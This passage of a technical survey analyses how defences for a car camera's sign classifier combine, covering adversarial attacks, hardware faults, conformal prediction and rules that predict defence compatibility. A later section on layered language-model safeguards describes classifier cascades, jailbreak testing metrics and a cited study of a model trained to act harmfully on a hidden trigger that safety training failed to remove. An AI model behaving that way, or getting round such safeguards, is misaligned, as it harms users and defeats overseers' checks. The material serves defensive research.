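On the healthy chip, eight scores are at or below 0.60, so eight of the ten sets contain the true label. On the faulty chip, only six sets contain it, so coverage drops from 80% to 60%. The sets can still look just as certain. For example, with the damaged bias described above, the stop sign gets the set {yield}, which contains a single wrong label.

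Coverage can fall by at most the share of images whose scores the fault pushes over the threshold, which is two in ten here. The manufacturer can estimate this share by running the same labelled images through intact and simulated faulty copies of the network. We know from the mathematics that the guarantee no longer applies, but measurements of how far coverage drops on real faulty chips are hard to find, as are measurements of calibration on them.

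Recalibrating on the faulty chip would restore the coverage. If the threshold rose to 0.84, eight of the ten sets would again contain the true label, but the sets would be larger. A sign with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 would get three labels instead of one. Recalibration also requires labelled images after the fault has appeared, which a car on the road doesn't have.

A more practical option is to calibrate at the factory with a different random pattern of bit errors for each calibration image. The guarantee then holds on average over images and chips, if real errors follow the same distribution as the simulated ones. Coverage can still be much lower in individual cars. If 90% of chips have 84% coverage and the other 10% have 44%, the average is 80%, but drivers with the worse chips can't tell that they have them. The simulated distribution may also be wrong. *From Arithmetic to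 Logic* (2026) treats independent bit flips as a first approximation, because real faults can arrive in bursts or disable a whole line of memory, and such faults can distort an entire layer more often than independent flips would.

### The uncertainty fingerprint

If a fault changes the network's outputs, a manufacturer might use the change to detect the fault. Much of the research on this comes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. *Scalable and Efficient Uncertainty Estimation and Reduction in Edge-AI Accelerators* (Ahmed, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty about a prediction from uncertainty about whether the chip is working properly.

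One way to detect faults is to run a stored test input periodically and check whether the output has shifted. *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2023) does this for analog in-memory chips with a single input that takes up 0.0123 MB. It reports detecting up to 24% more faults than existing methods, some of which need 10,000 test inputs. *Few-Shot Testing* (2024) also uses a single test input, and avoids the hardware changes that a full Bayesian network would require on such a chip. But a test input can only reveal faults that are present while it runs, so it will usually miss a brief error during an ordinary prediction.

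To check every prediction, Ahmed and Tahoori (2024), in *Concurrent Self-testing of Neural Networks Using Uncertainty Fingerprint*, added a second output layer to the network. The largest value in this layer is the fingerprint. After training the network normally, they froze it and trained only the new layer to bring the fingerprint close to 1 on every image, by minimising

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(1-\max f(x_n)\big)^2$$

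where f(xₙ) holds the new layer's outputs for image n, N is the number of images in the batch and α sets the strength of the loss. This training uses no simulated faults. The fingerprints of a healthy network vary around 1, and the detector raises an alarm when one falls outside the usual range.

Ahmed and Tahoori tested this on four binary networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, by fixing or flipping random weights and intermediate values in software. They report that up to 100% of images triggered the alarm on a faulty network. (They call this share fault coverage, which has nothing to do with the coverage of conformal sets.) On CIFAR-10, the results for permanent faults were less impressive:

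| Permanent faults | Effect on accuracy | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.72% |
| 5% | Falls by about 2% | About 20% |
| 15% | Network no longer usable | About 85% (median) |

The paper treats the missed faults at the 5% rate as harmless because accuracy barely fell. They may be harmless to the predicted labels, but the paper didn't measure whether they shifted the probabilities enough to harm the network's calibration.

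False alarms on healthy networks ranged from 7.25% to 12.5% across the four datasets. The limits exclude the lowest 2.5% and highest 5% of healthy fingerprints, so a rate of about 7.5% is expected. Ahmed and Tahoori also discarded unusual values before setting the limits, which narrowed the range and probably explains most of the false alarms above that rate. Wider limits reduced false alarms to between 5.75% and 8.65%, but also lowered the detection rate by about 2%.

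At a false-alarm rate of 9.72%, the camera would raise a false alarm for roughly one sign in ten. It could instead report a fault only when at least ten of 20 different signs trigger the detector. On a healthy chip, this would happen about once in 180,000 groups of 20 if the alarms were independent. A badly damaged chip that flags 85% of images would nearly always reach ten. A mildly damaged chip that flags 20% would average only four alarms in 20 signs, but over 200 signs it would average 40, compared with 19 on a healthy chip. Counting alarms doesn't help with a fault that lasts for only one image.

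Ordinary confidence was a much worse fault detector. Ahmed and Tahoori compared the fingerprint with an earlier method by Gavarini and colleagues that uses the network's highest score. That method caught every fault only at false-alarm rates of 45% to 69% on CIFAR-10 and 97% to 98% on SVHN, a set of house-number photos. This is direct evidence that a network's confidence often looks normal when its hardware is damaged.

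The fingerprint adds between 0.2% and 5.5% to the number of parameters and at most 0.044% to the number of multiplications, while Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes adds 1,900% to the multiplications. The fingerprint itself didn't change accuracy, but setting aside a fifth of the training images for the new layer may have lowered accuracy by up to one percentage point. The method relies on new images resembling the training images, so an unfamiliar roadworks sign could set off the fault alarm. The stored reference image described earlier would help distinguish unfamiliar images from hardware faults.

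### Reading the scores of the wrong labels

A confident error can show in the scores of the labels the classifier didn't choose. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) gives the example of a handwritten five that a digit classifier labelled a seven after a single bit flip. The score for "six" is normally the lowest for a real seven, but here it was among the highest, and the scores as a whole still resembled those of a five.

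They trained a small second network to recognise such patterns. It receives all the scores from the main network and estimates whether a fault has caused an error. Half of its training examples were fault-caused errors. The rest were correct predictions, half of them from intact networks and half from networks with a flipped bit that did no harm. Tests on data with the same mixture gave these results:

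| Main network | Dataset | Fault-caused errors detected | False alarms | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | ImageNet | 95.40% | 2.57% | 1.03% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 92.31% | 3.79% | 0.86% |
| MNASNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.18% | 7.61% | 0.35% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 93.72% | 7.15% | 0.32% |
| MobileNetV3-S | CIFAR-10 | 91.45% | 11.99% | 1.13% |

The false alarms matter more in use than in this test, where half the examples were errors. If a fault causes one wrong prediction in 1,000, more than 99% of the alarms for MobileNetV3 would be false, and about 96% even for EfficientNetV2. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and repeating the prediction after an alarm. This adds little work if alarms are rare, but with MobileNetV3 the camera would have to do it for about one image in eight.

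Every test image was also one that the healthy network classified correctly, so the table doesn't show how the detector handles ordinary mistakes. A separate comparison on full validation sets without faults is less favourable, with the detector reaching 81.62% accuracy for ResNet-50, which itself classifies 80.86% of images correctly. If the detector's accuracy measures how often it correctly judged whether ResNet-50 was right, it did barely better than a detector that never raised an alarm. In that case, it would complement an uncertainty estimate but not replace one.

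Cano-Páez and colleagues also tested the detector on many simultaneous bit flips, although they had trained it only on single flips. At one flip per million bits, the detector's accuracy fell by about 11 points for MobileNetV3 and 16 points for EfficientNetV2. At one flip per 10,000 bits, its accuracy largely recovered for MobileNetV3, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a detector can score well by raising an alarm on every image when the main network is almost always wrong.

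### Does fault-aware training help or hide the damage?

Fault-aware training could make uncertainty estimates more reliable by keeping a damaged network's outputs close to those of a healthy one. Measurements by Stutz and colleagues offer some support. Clipping the weights more tightly almost always narrowed the gap between the network's confidence with intact weights and its confidence at a 1% bit error rate. But at the tightest limit, 0.025, the network could no longer reach high confidence and made more errors even without faults.

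A smaller gap in confidence between healthy and faulty chips doesn't guarantee good calibration. Suppose a network has 95% accuracy and 95% confidence on a healthy chip. If faults reduce its accuracy to 80% but its confidence only to 94%, it is overconfident by 14 percentage points. Clipping helps calibration only to the extent that it also preserves accuracy.

*BayesFT* (Ye, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents a fault-tolerance method for analog memory whose stored weights drift. It models the drift by multiplying each weight by e^λ, where λ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. When σ is 0.6, about two thirds of the weights end up between 0.55 and 1.82 times their original value. The method places dropout after each layer except the last and alternates between training the weights and choosing new dropout rates. To choose the rates, it uses a statistical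 model of the earlier trials to predict which ones will give the lowest loss under drift. The "Bayes" in the name refers to this search, not to uncertainty estimation.

At σ = 0.6, accuracy on German traffic signs was about 70% with BayesFT and 10% with ordinary training. Adversarial weight perturbation did worst of all the methods on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues attribute this to training failures caused by the strong attack on the weights. They report accuracy but no measure of uncertainty.

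The finished BayesFT network contains dropout layers, so a manufacturer could leave them on and use Monte Carlo dropout without retraining. *Hardware-Aware Neural Dropout Search for Reliable Uncertainty Prediction on FPGA* (2024) describes the theoretical basis for this, which treats dropout in both training and use as approximate Bayesian inference. Whether it would work well with BayesFT is an open question, because the search chooses dropout rates that keep loss low under drift, and those rates may make the outputs vary too much or too little between passes.

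Fault-aware training might also make faults harder to detect. Ahmed and Tahoori advise against using dropout or random image changes while training the fingerprint layer, because the layer might learn to ignore variation and then miss faults. They present no experiment on this, and their advice concerns only that layer, but the same argument could apply to the whole network.

Suppose healthy fingerprints have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the alarm sounds outside the range from 0.90 to 1.10. A fault that moves the mean to 0.80 triggers the alarm on 98% of images. If fault-aware training keeps the mean at 0.95, the same fault triggers it on only 16%. This drop is harmless if the predictions and their probabilities have recovered too, but dangerous if some labels are still wrong. One could test this by injecting the same faults into networks with and without fault-aware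 training, then comparing detection rates only on images where the fault changed the label.

Until someone runs that experiment, the safest order is to finish the fault-aware training first, then fit the detector and the conformal threshold to the finished network. Any later change to the weights would alter the scores that both depend on. A detector like that of Cano-Páez and colleagues would also need new examples of errors caused by faults, because the errors that remain after fault-aware training may differ from those of an ordinary network.

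## Do several defences against the same attack add up?

Most of the combinations so far pair defences against different problems. The manufacturer could also stack several defences against attacked images, hoping that each catches what the others miss. If two defences each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the failure rate stays at 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

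Most real defences lie somewhere in between. If two defences each fail with probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If p is 10% and ρ is 0.5, both defences fail 5.5% of the time, so the second defence roughly halves the failure rate instead of dividing it by ten.

### Why an attacker breaks the independence assumption

The formula treats attacks as random draws, but an attacker can choose which attack to use. Suppose 1% of sticker designs beat both of the camera's defences. Somebody who buys the same camera can test designs at home and use only a successful one on the road. Trying 100 unrelated designs gives a 63% chance of finding one that works, and trying 500 gives a 99% chance. The second defence makes the search about ten times as long, but it doesn't stop a successful design once the attacker has found it.

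An attacker who can compute gradients doesn't need luck either. Suppose that fooling one defence takes a change of size 0.10 in some direction, and fooling the other takes a change of 0.10 at right angles to it. A change that does both has size

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.14$$

An attacker therefore needs a change only 41% larger to defeat two completely unrelated defences than to defeat one, at least while the network behaves roughly linearly. If the two directions coincide, the same change of 0.10 defeats both. Defences often overlap in this way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites earlier evidence that adversarial examples transfer between models to the extent that the models share structure, and that the alignment of the models' gradients predicts how well the examples transfer.

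Stacking two defences helps most when any change that brings one closer to failure moves the other further from it. There may then be no small change that defeats both.

### Ensembles of weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of defences against adaptive attacks. The first, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Reducing the colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few, so the two seem complementary. In the original tests, where attacks ignored the defence, the detector was correct on 99.74% of images.

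The second combination uses one general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the ten classes. The third adds three separately published detectors to one classifier and rejects an image if any detector flags it.

He and colleagues did not limit the size of the attack, so they have no robust accuracy at a fixed ε. They started from images that the network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that made it fail without being detected. Against feature squeezing and the specialists, they succeeded on every image. The table gives the average total change, measured as in the smoothing bound, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

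| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Full combination | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 | 3 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 | 3 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 | 21 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 | 1, plus the detectors |

The pass counts follow from the designs. For scale, changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness levels gives a total change of 1.74, so all the CIFAR-10 changes in the table are small.

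The feature-squeezing figure of 0.945 for colour reduction alone on CIFAR-10 is probably too high, which would explain why adding smoothing appears to weaken the defence. An image that gets past the full detector must nearly always fool the classifier after colour reduction too, so the search against colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. Smoothing by itself gave no protection on CIFAR-10, where the average change was 0.205, so the combination was in effect a single weak defence, colour reduction.

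The three detectors failed for a different reason. One examines the image, one examines the network's inner layers, and one measures how unusual the final hidden layer looks. Attacks built against the image detector also got past the final-layer detector in 96% of cases, and attacks built against the inner-layer detector did so in 92%. Attacks built against the final-layer detector got past the image detector in only 21% of cases and the inner-layer detector in only 18%. The final-layer detector therefore added very little to the other two.

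These experiments used at most 100 images per dataset and networks without adversarial training, so they are mainly evidence against relying on weak components. *ATHENA* (2020) argues instead that weak defences can complement each other if there are enough of them and they are diverse. It trains each classifier on images transformed in a different way and combines the classifiers' answers, for example by majority vote. This is based on the observation that different transformations work against different types of attack. That variety helps against a fixed list of attacks, but an attacker who targets the vote needs to fool only a majority of the classifiers. A version with 20 classifiers would also take 20 passes per image.

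### Adding test-time defences to robust models

Other defences do extra optimisation on each image when the network is already in use. Some try to "purify" the image before classifying it, and others adjust the network's internal values. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine such methods on CIFAR-10 with attacks suited to each one. Five of the nine start from a network that is already robust:

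| Defence added to a robust network | Network alone | With defence, as first reported | With defence, retested | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer designed to settle at a stable output | 53.9% | 57.76% | 52.2% | 2× |
| Purification guided by an attack detector | 49.3% | 52.65% | 43.8% | 40× |
| Counter-change that raises the loss for all labels | 63.0% | 65.70% | 61.0% | 46× |
| Purification guided by natural image structure | 59.4% | 63.83% | 58.4% | 407× |
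| Counter-change that raises confidence in the first answer | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% | 8× |

All five original papers reported an improvement, but none of these improvements appeared in the retest. Croce and colleagues conclude that four of the defences weakened the network. The loss of 5.5 points from detector-guided purification is fairly convincing, since the same method also lost about five points on CIFAR-100. Differences of one or two points are less convincing, because most of these tests used 1,000 images. For methods with differences that small, it is safer to conclude only that they don't help.

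The last defence in the table could not have worked, because it strengthens whichever label the network chose first and so leaves wrong answers wrong. It only makes the gradients less useful to some attacks. An attack that ignored confidence scores succeeded as often with the defence as without it.

A purification step can cause errors because it changes every image, including those the robust network would have classified correctly. It may push an attacked image that was just on the right side of the boundary between two labels onto the wrong side.

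Weak testing explains the original figures. Several papers attacked the network without the added defence, then tested the defended version on the resulting images. Some used AutoAttack, which leaves an image unchanged when it fails, so most of the images produced by attacking a robust network were clean. With the stable-output layer, accuracy was 60.9% in such a test and 52.2% in one that kept the changes from failed attacks.

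The other four methods raised the robustness of networks that had little or none to begin with. Purification with a generative model, which learns what natural images look like, raised robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, compared with the 69.71% originally claimed, and took 176 times the inference time. Ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 33.7% with no extra inference time. On the microcontroller that takes 95 ms per pass, the slowest defence in the table would need about 39 seconds per sign.

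Research has since moved to purification with diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it in stages, ideally along with the attacker's change. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies from 2024 and 2025 found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of these defences because it can't get useful gradients through the purification. *NADD* (2026) reports that its own purification method is less robust than adversarial training under PGD but more robust under AutoAttack. This is the pattern one would expect if AutoAttack overestimates purification, so the PGD result deserves more weight. *NADD* also points out that purification has the advantage of not being tied to one type of perturbation, as adversarial training is.

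### Adversarial training with randomised smoothing

Some combinations do help. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combined adversarial training with randomised smoothing and compared the result with the best earlier smoothed classifiers, which had trained on noisy images only. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which smoothing proves that no change up to the given size can alter the label:

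| Size of change | CIFAR-10, noise only | CIFAR-10, with adversarial training | ImageNet, noise only | ImageNet, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 49% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | – | – |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 19% | 28% |

Adversarial training makes the network more consistent under noise, and smoothing turns that consistency into a guarantee. If training raises the share of noisy copies that get the winning label from 84% to 97.7%, the earlier formula gives a provable radius of 2σ instead of σ. The attacker can't undo this gain by adapting, because the proof covers every change within the radius. The adversarially trained classifiers also abstained less often. At a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the abstention rate fell from 29.5% to 5.8%.

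The training has to target the smoothed classifier. For an image x′ with label y, the attack used in training raises

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F(x'+\eta)_y\big]$$

where η is random noise and F(·)_y is the network's probability for the correct label. This is the loss of the average prediction. Averaging the losses of the individual noisy copies gives a much weaker attack, the same mistake that made Bayesian networks look robust. Salman and colleagues also tried the obvious shortcut of adversarially training the network in the ordinary way and smoothing it afterwards. It gave noticeably lower certified accuracy. Two good defences that nobody had trained to work together were worth less than the same two trained jointly.

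Part of the improvement may come from selection. For each radius on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues chose the best of up to 640 combinations of settings, while the earlier results were selected from far fewer. But selection alone is unlikely to produce gains of 11 to 16 points, and single representative models also beat the earlier ones.

With T attack steps and m noisy copies, training takes m(T+1) passes per batch. The CIFAR-10 settings range from 3 to 88 passes. On ImageNet, one or two attack steps with a single noisy copy were enough for the gains in the table. Training took up to six days on four GPUs, compared with about two days for noise alone.

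Inference takes as much computation as smoothing alone, which is the problem for the camera. Salman and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which would take more than two and a half hours on the microcontroller. The guarantees are also modest at the usual attack strength. For a total change of 1.75 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy was 24%, up from 10% without adversarial training.

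### Training against several kinds of perturbation

A car camera faces more than one kind of attack. Besides adding faint noise or stickers, someone could tilt the sign. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against small changes to every pixel (ε of 4) together with either sparse changes, which affect only a few pixels, or small rotations and shifts. For each training image, they built an attack of each kind and trained on the worst one. The table gives accuracy when the attacker can choose the more damaging kind for each image:

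| Network | Small or sparse changes | Small changes or rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on small changes only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Trained on the other kind only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained on both | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Trained on both, attacks blended within one image | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| Best possible if the two did not interfere | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of attack is clearly worthwhile, but the result is about five points below the best possible. Blended attacks, which use, for instance, half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise, lowered the result in the last column by almost ten more points, even though the network had trained on both kinds.

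An artificial example shows why defences against different kinds of attack can interfere. Suppose an image has one strong feature, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other and is nearly always right. It also has 10,000 faint features, each averaging +0.02 or −0.02, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.04 reverses the average of that sum but hardly affects the strong feature. An attacker who can change a single feature by 2 can flip the strong feature but moves the sum by at most 2. The network has to rely on either the strong feature or the sum, and each is vulnerable to one of the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier here can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, which is no better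 than guessing.

Tramèr and Boneh warn that averaging two classifiers, each robust to one kind of perturbation, may produce an ensemble that is robust to neither. If an attacker makes the vulnerable classifier very confident in a wrong label, that classifier can outweigh the other in the average.

On MNIST, training against three kinds of pixel change at once gave only about 50% robust accuracy. The training also masked the network's gradients, so gradient-based attacks made it look more robust than it was. A manufacturer who trains against several kinds of attack should include some tests that don't use gradients.

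Each additional kind of attack adds computation. With ten steps for each, training takes 11 passes per batch for one kind, about 21 for the worst of two and about 31 for the worst of three. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) brings this back to about 11 by picking one kind at random each time. *RAMP* (2024) notes that random sampling keeps clean accuracy relatively high but is no better than training on the worst case when the attacker can choose the kind of attack. Fine-tuning can also reduce computation. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) starts from a network robust to one kind of change and quickly extends its provable robustness to others, using a loss designed to preserve the original protection.

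### Layered safeguards for language models

Companies that run language models also stack defences, mostly to stop people from obtaining dangerous information. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen users' messages and the main model's answers, trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic measured a 23.7% increase in computation per answer and a 0.38% increase in the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. If the second figure means percentage points, it is about 19 extra refusals, some of which may have been justified.

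The effect of a second layer depends on how the layers are connected. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of dangerous requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Arrangement | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 10% | 1% |
| Either classifier can block | 1% | 1.99% |
| Second checks what the first flags, and both must agree | 19% | 0.01% |

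In the last arrangement, called a cascade, the second classifier runs only on flagged requests, which saves most of its computation. If it adds 24% to the computation for an answer but runs on only 5% of requests, the average increase is 1.2%, plus the first classifier's own computation. The first classifier has to err towards flagging too many requests, because the second never checks the attacks it misses.

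*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs: the earlier pair of classifiers, a single classifier for the whole exchange, a cascade, and the version built for production, which is also a cascade. The production version's first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's internal values, which needs almost no extra computation. Its second stage combines a probe with an external classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this version was the most robust and the most efficient of the four, and its developers consider its refusal rates acceptable. Probes and external classifiers use different information, which may make their errors less correlated.

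Anthropic measures the remaining failures by counting the serious vulnerabilities testers find per thousand queries. A vulnerability is serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each scoring at least half as well as an answer from an unprotected model. When attackers adapt, this measure is better than the share of attacks blocked because it reflects how much searching a success takes. But it leaves out attacks that work on five or fewer of the questions, and it depends on how skilled and motivated the testers are.

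Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many of them would fail under the same conditions. Their comparison is theoretical and doesn't measure how correlated the failures are, but they cite one experiment that supports their conclusion. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to behave harmfully when it saw a hidden trigger, and three standard kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, could not reliably remove the behaviour, even in combination. All three depend on seeing the bad behaviour during training, which is unlikely if nobody knows the trigger. Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable technique that fails under different conditions can be more useful than a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

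### When one language-model defence increases another risk

A defence can also work as intended and make something else worse. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured nine risks related to safety, fairness and privacy in 32 language models, before and after a defence was added. They looked only at risks that the defence was not meant to affect. Of 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed statistically significant changes, most of them for the worse. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results at the usual 5% threshold.

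Defences meant to improve fairness mostly increased privacy risks, while privacy defences had mixed effects on fairness. Some side effects did not show up when testers asked directly for private information, only under stronger tests. To check whether any fine-tuning would do the same damage, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned models by a similar amount on harmless data in four cases, and the extra risk did not appear.

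The size of the problem is harder to judge because the increases are relative. Some risks more than doubled, but a rise from 1% to 2.1% of answers would count as more than doubling. One of the nine risks is refusing harmless questions, a fairly predictable result of training a model to refuse more.

Their remedy resembles the frozen layers in RESQ. They identified units in the network that affected the two risks in opposite directions, then froze those units' weights while training the defence. In five selected cases, this method offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in the side risk and still met the target for the original defence. Above 100%, the side risk ended up lower than before the defence.

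All the defences in this study changed the model, by training it further, editing it or removing knowledge from it. A classifier that only screens inputs and outputs doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause this kind of damage. Its main side effects are extra computation and wrongly refused requests, which are much easier to measure.

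## Can compatibility be predicted, or must each combination be tested?

Testing a combination directly means training several versions of the sign classifier, several times each. A rule that predicted the result would save most of that work. Duddu and colleagues propose one called Def\Con, which uses a short description of each defence to classify a pair as compatible or conflicting without training a network.

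### Four questions about two defences

Def\Con takes the defences in the order in which the developer applies them and asks up to four questions:

1. Do both act at the same stage? The possible stages are before training (changes to the data), during training, and after training (changes to the finished network, its inputs or its outputs). If the stages differ, skip to question 3.
2. Does the second defence make a global change, meaning one that affects the whole network or every training image? If it does, it will probably overwrite the first defence, and the pair conflicts. If it changes only a few images or predictions, or nothing at all, the pair is compatible.
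3. Does the first defence rely on a weakness of the network? If it doesn't, the pair is compatible.
4. Does the second defence remove that weakness? If it does, the pair conflicts.

Backdoor watermarking, which Szyller and Asokan combined with adversarial training, leads to the fourth question. To recognise stolen copies of a network, its owner adds 100 unrelated images with random labels to the training data. For a CIFAR-10 network, Szyller and Asokan used traffic signs labelled as animals or vehicles. A stolen copy gives these images the same labels, while a network that somebody else trained would not. The watermark relies on a weakness that an attacker could also use to plant a hidden trigger. Duddu and colleagues reason that adversarial training suppresses such triggers, so Def\Con predicts a conflict.

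Szyller and Asokan did find a conflict, but the watermark was not the part that suffered:

| Dataset | Watermark images recognised, watermark alone | With adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training alone | With watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| FashionMNIST | 99% | 99% | 69% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 97% | 82% | 65% |

The watermark survived on all three datasets, and adversarial robustness fell. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the randomly labelled images lie closer to the ordinary ones than they look, making it easier for an attack to find a wrong label. The mechanism behind Def\Con's prediction did appear with a different watermark, which marks a dataset by faintly changing a tenth of its images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut that watermark's detection signal from 0.202 to 0.003, too weak to prove anything, while robust accuracy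 stayed at 81%.

A correct prediction can still mislead if the reason given for it is wrong. An owner who trusted the explanation would try to strengthen the watermark, which didn't need strengthening. Szyller and Asokan tried training on the watermark images separately, without adversarial perturbations, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only rose from 65% to 69%. The same change resolved a conflict between watermarking and differential privacy on MNIST, raising recognition of the watermark images from 36% to 97%.

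The size of the conflict is uncertain because the attack was probably too weak. The small network's 82% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 10 is implausibly high, well above the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached under AutoAttack with an enormous amount of computation.

### How accurate are the predictions?

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, which calls two defences compatible if they act at different stages and conflicting if they act at the same stage. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of compatible pairs classified correctly and the share of conflicting pairs classified correctly.

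| Rule and pairs | Compatible pairs, correct | Conflicting pairs, correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Def\Con, eight known pairs | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| Stage rule, eight known pairs | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| Def\Con, 30 new pairs | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| Def\Con, 30 new pairs after tuning | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |
| Stage rule, 30 new pairs | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |

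On the known pairs, Def\Con scores 90% (the average of 80% and 100%), and the stage rule scores 40% (the average of 80% and 0%). The stage rule is a weak baseline, since calling every pair compatible would score 50%.

The paper's headline comparison for new pairs, 86% for Def\Con against 36% for the stage rule, mixes results from before and after tuning. Duddu and colleagues adjusted the settings of the three pairs that Def\Con had wrongly called compatible, to see whether the conflicts would disappear. One conflict disappeared under one of the 18 settings they tried, and they then counted that pair as compatible. Counting it as compatible also raises the stage rule's score to 37%. Before tuning, the fair comparison is 81% for Def\Con against 36% for the stage rule.

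The 90% deserves less weight than the 81%, because Duddu and colleagues developed the rules using the earlier studies that supplied the eight known pairs. One correct prediction also depends on their doubtful classification of a pair of fairness and privacy methods as making local changes to the data. Their own definition lists generating data for privacy or fairness as a global change. If those changes are global, Def\Con mispredicts that pair and its score on the known pairs drops to 80%.

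All three of Def\Con's errors on the new pairs were missed conflicts, which are worse for a manufacturer than false alarms. One was the conflict between adversarial training and later pruning. Robust accuracy fell from 76.59% to 46.00% on clothing images and from 37.38% to zero on faces, and no setting Duddu and colleagues tried prevented the drop. By contrast, Dangarikar and Merkel removed 40% of the weights from an adversarially trained digit classifier, retrained it, and lost no robust accuracy. They pruned the smallest weights, while Duddu and colleagues pruned parts of the network that seemed to carry a hidden trigger. Def\Con would class both methods as global changes after training, so its prediction would be the same.

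Compatibility can also depend on the settings of each defence. Duddu and colleagues cite later work by Thakkar and colleagues, who built a watermark from adversarial examples larger than those used in adversarial training, which allowed the watermark and the robustness to coexist. A prediction for a type of defence is therefore only a first guess about a particular version of it.

### What the rules predict for the sign classifier

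Applied to the methods in the camera, the four questions give these verdicts:

| First | Second | Reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Fault-aware training | Same stage, and the second changes the whole network | Conflict |
| Adversarial training | Conformal prediction | The first relies on no weakness | Compatible |
| Fault-aware training | Conformal prediction | The first relies on no weakness | Compatible |
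| Fault-aware training | Fault detector fitted afterwards | The first relies on no weakness | Compatible |

Def\Con's prediction that adversarial training and fault-aware training are incompatible has no experimental support. Duddu and colleagues left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, because combining them would require changing the defences or training in an unusual order. None of the 38 pairs they scored reached the branch of Def\Con that gives this prediction.

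That branch assumes that one defence follows the other and overwrites it. This applies to a manufacturer who trains against attacks and then fine-tunes on clean images with bit errors, but not to a scheme in which every update uses attacked images and damaged weights together. Adversarial weight perturbation disturbs all the weights at every update and still improves robust accuracy. Even when the stages ran in sequence, RESQ's fault stage did not erase the attack stage's gain on ResNet-18, though its frozen layers may have helped.

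The two verdicts on conformal prediction are reasonable for coverage on a correctly calibrated network. But a yes-or-no verdict leaves out the larger prediction sets that adversarial training produces on clean images, and the possibility that a chip develops faults after calibration.

The last verdict shows a gap in Def\Con's rules. They check whether the first defence relies on a weakness that the second removes, but not the reverse, so they miss the possibility that fault-aware training hides faults from a detector fitted afterwards.

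Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain how a defence against one risk changes a network's exposure to another. They used this idea to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and experiments confirmed both. For hardware faults, though, the evidence that overfitting is the cause remains weak. *Amulet* (2025) presents a software library for measuring such interactions. It lists further factors, including model and dataset size, and notes that a comprehensive evaluation of them is still missing.

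### Do pairs settle a three-way combination?

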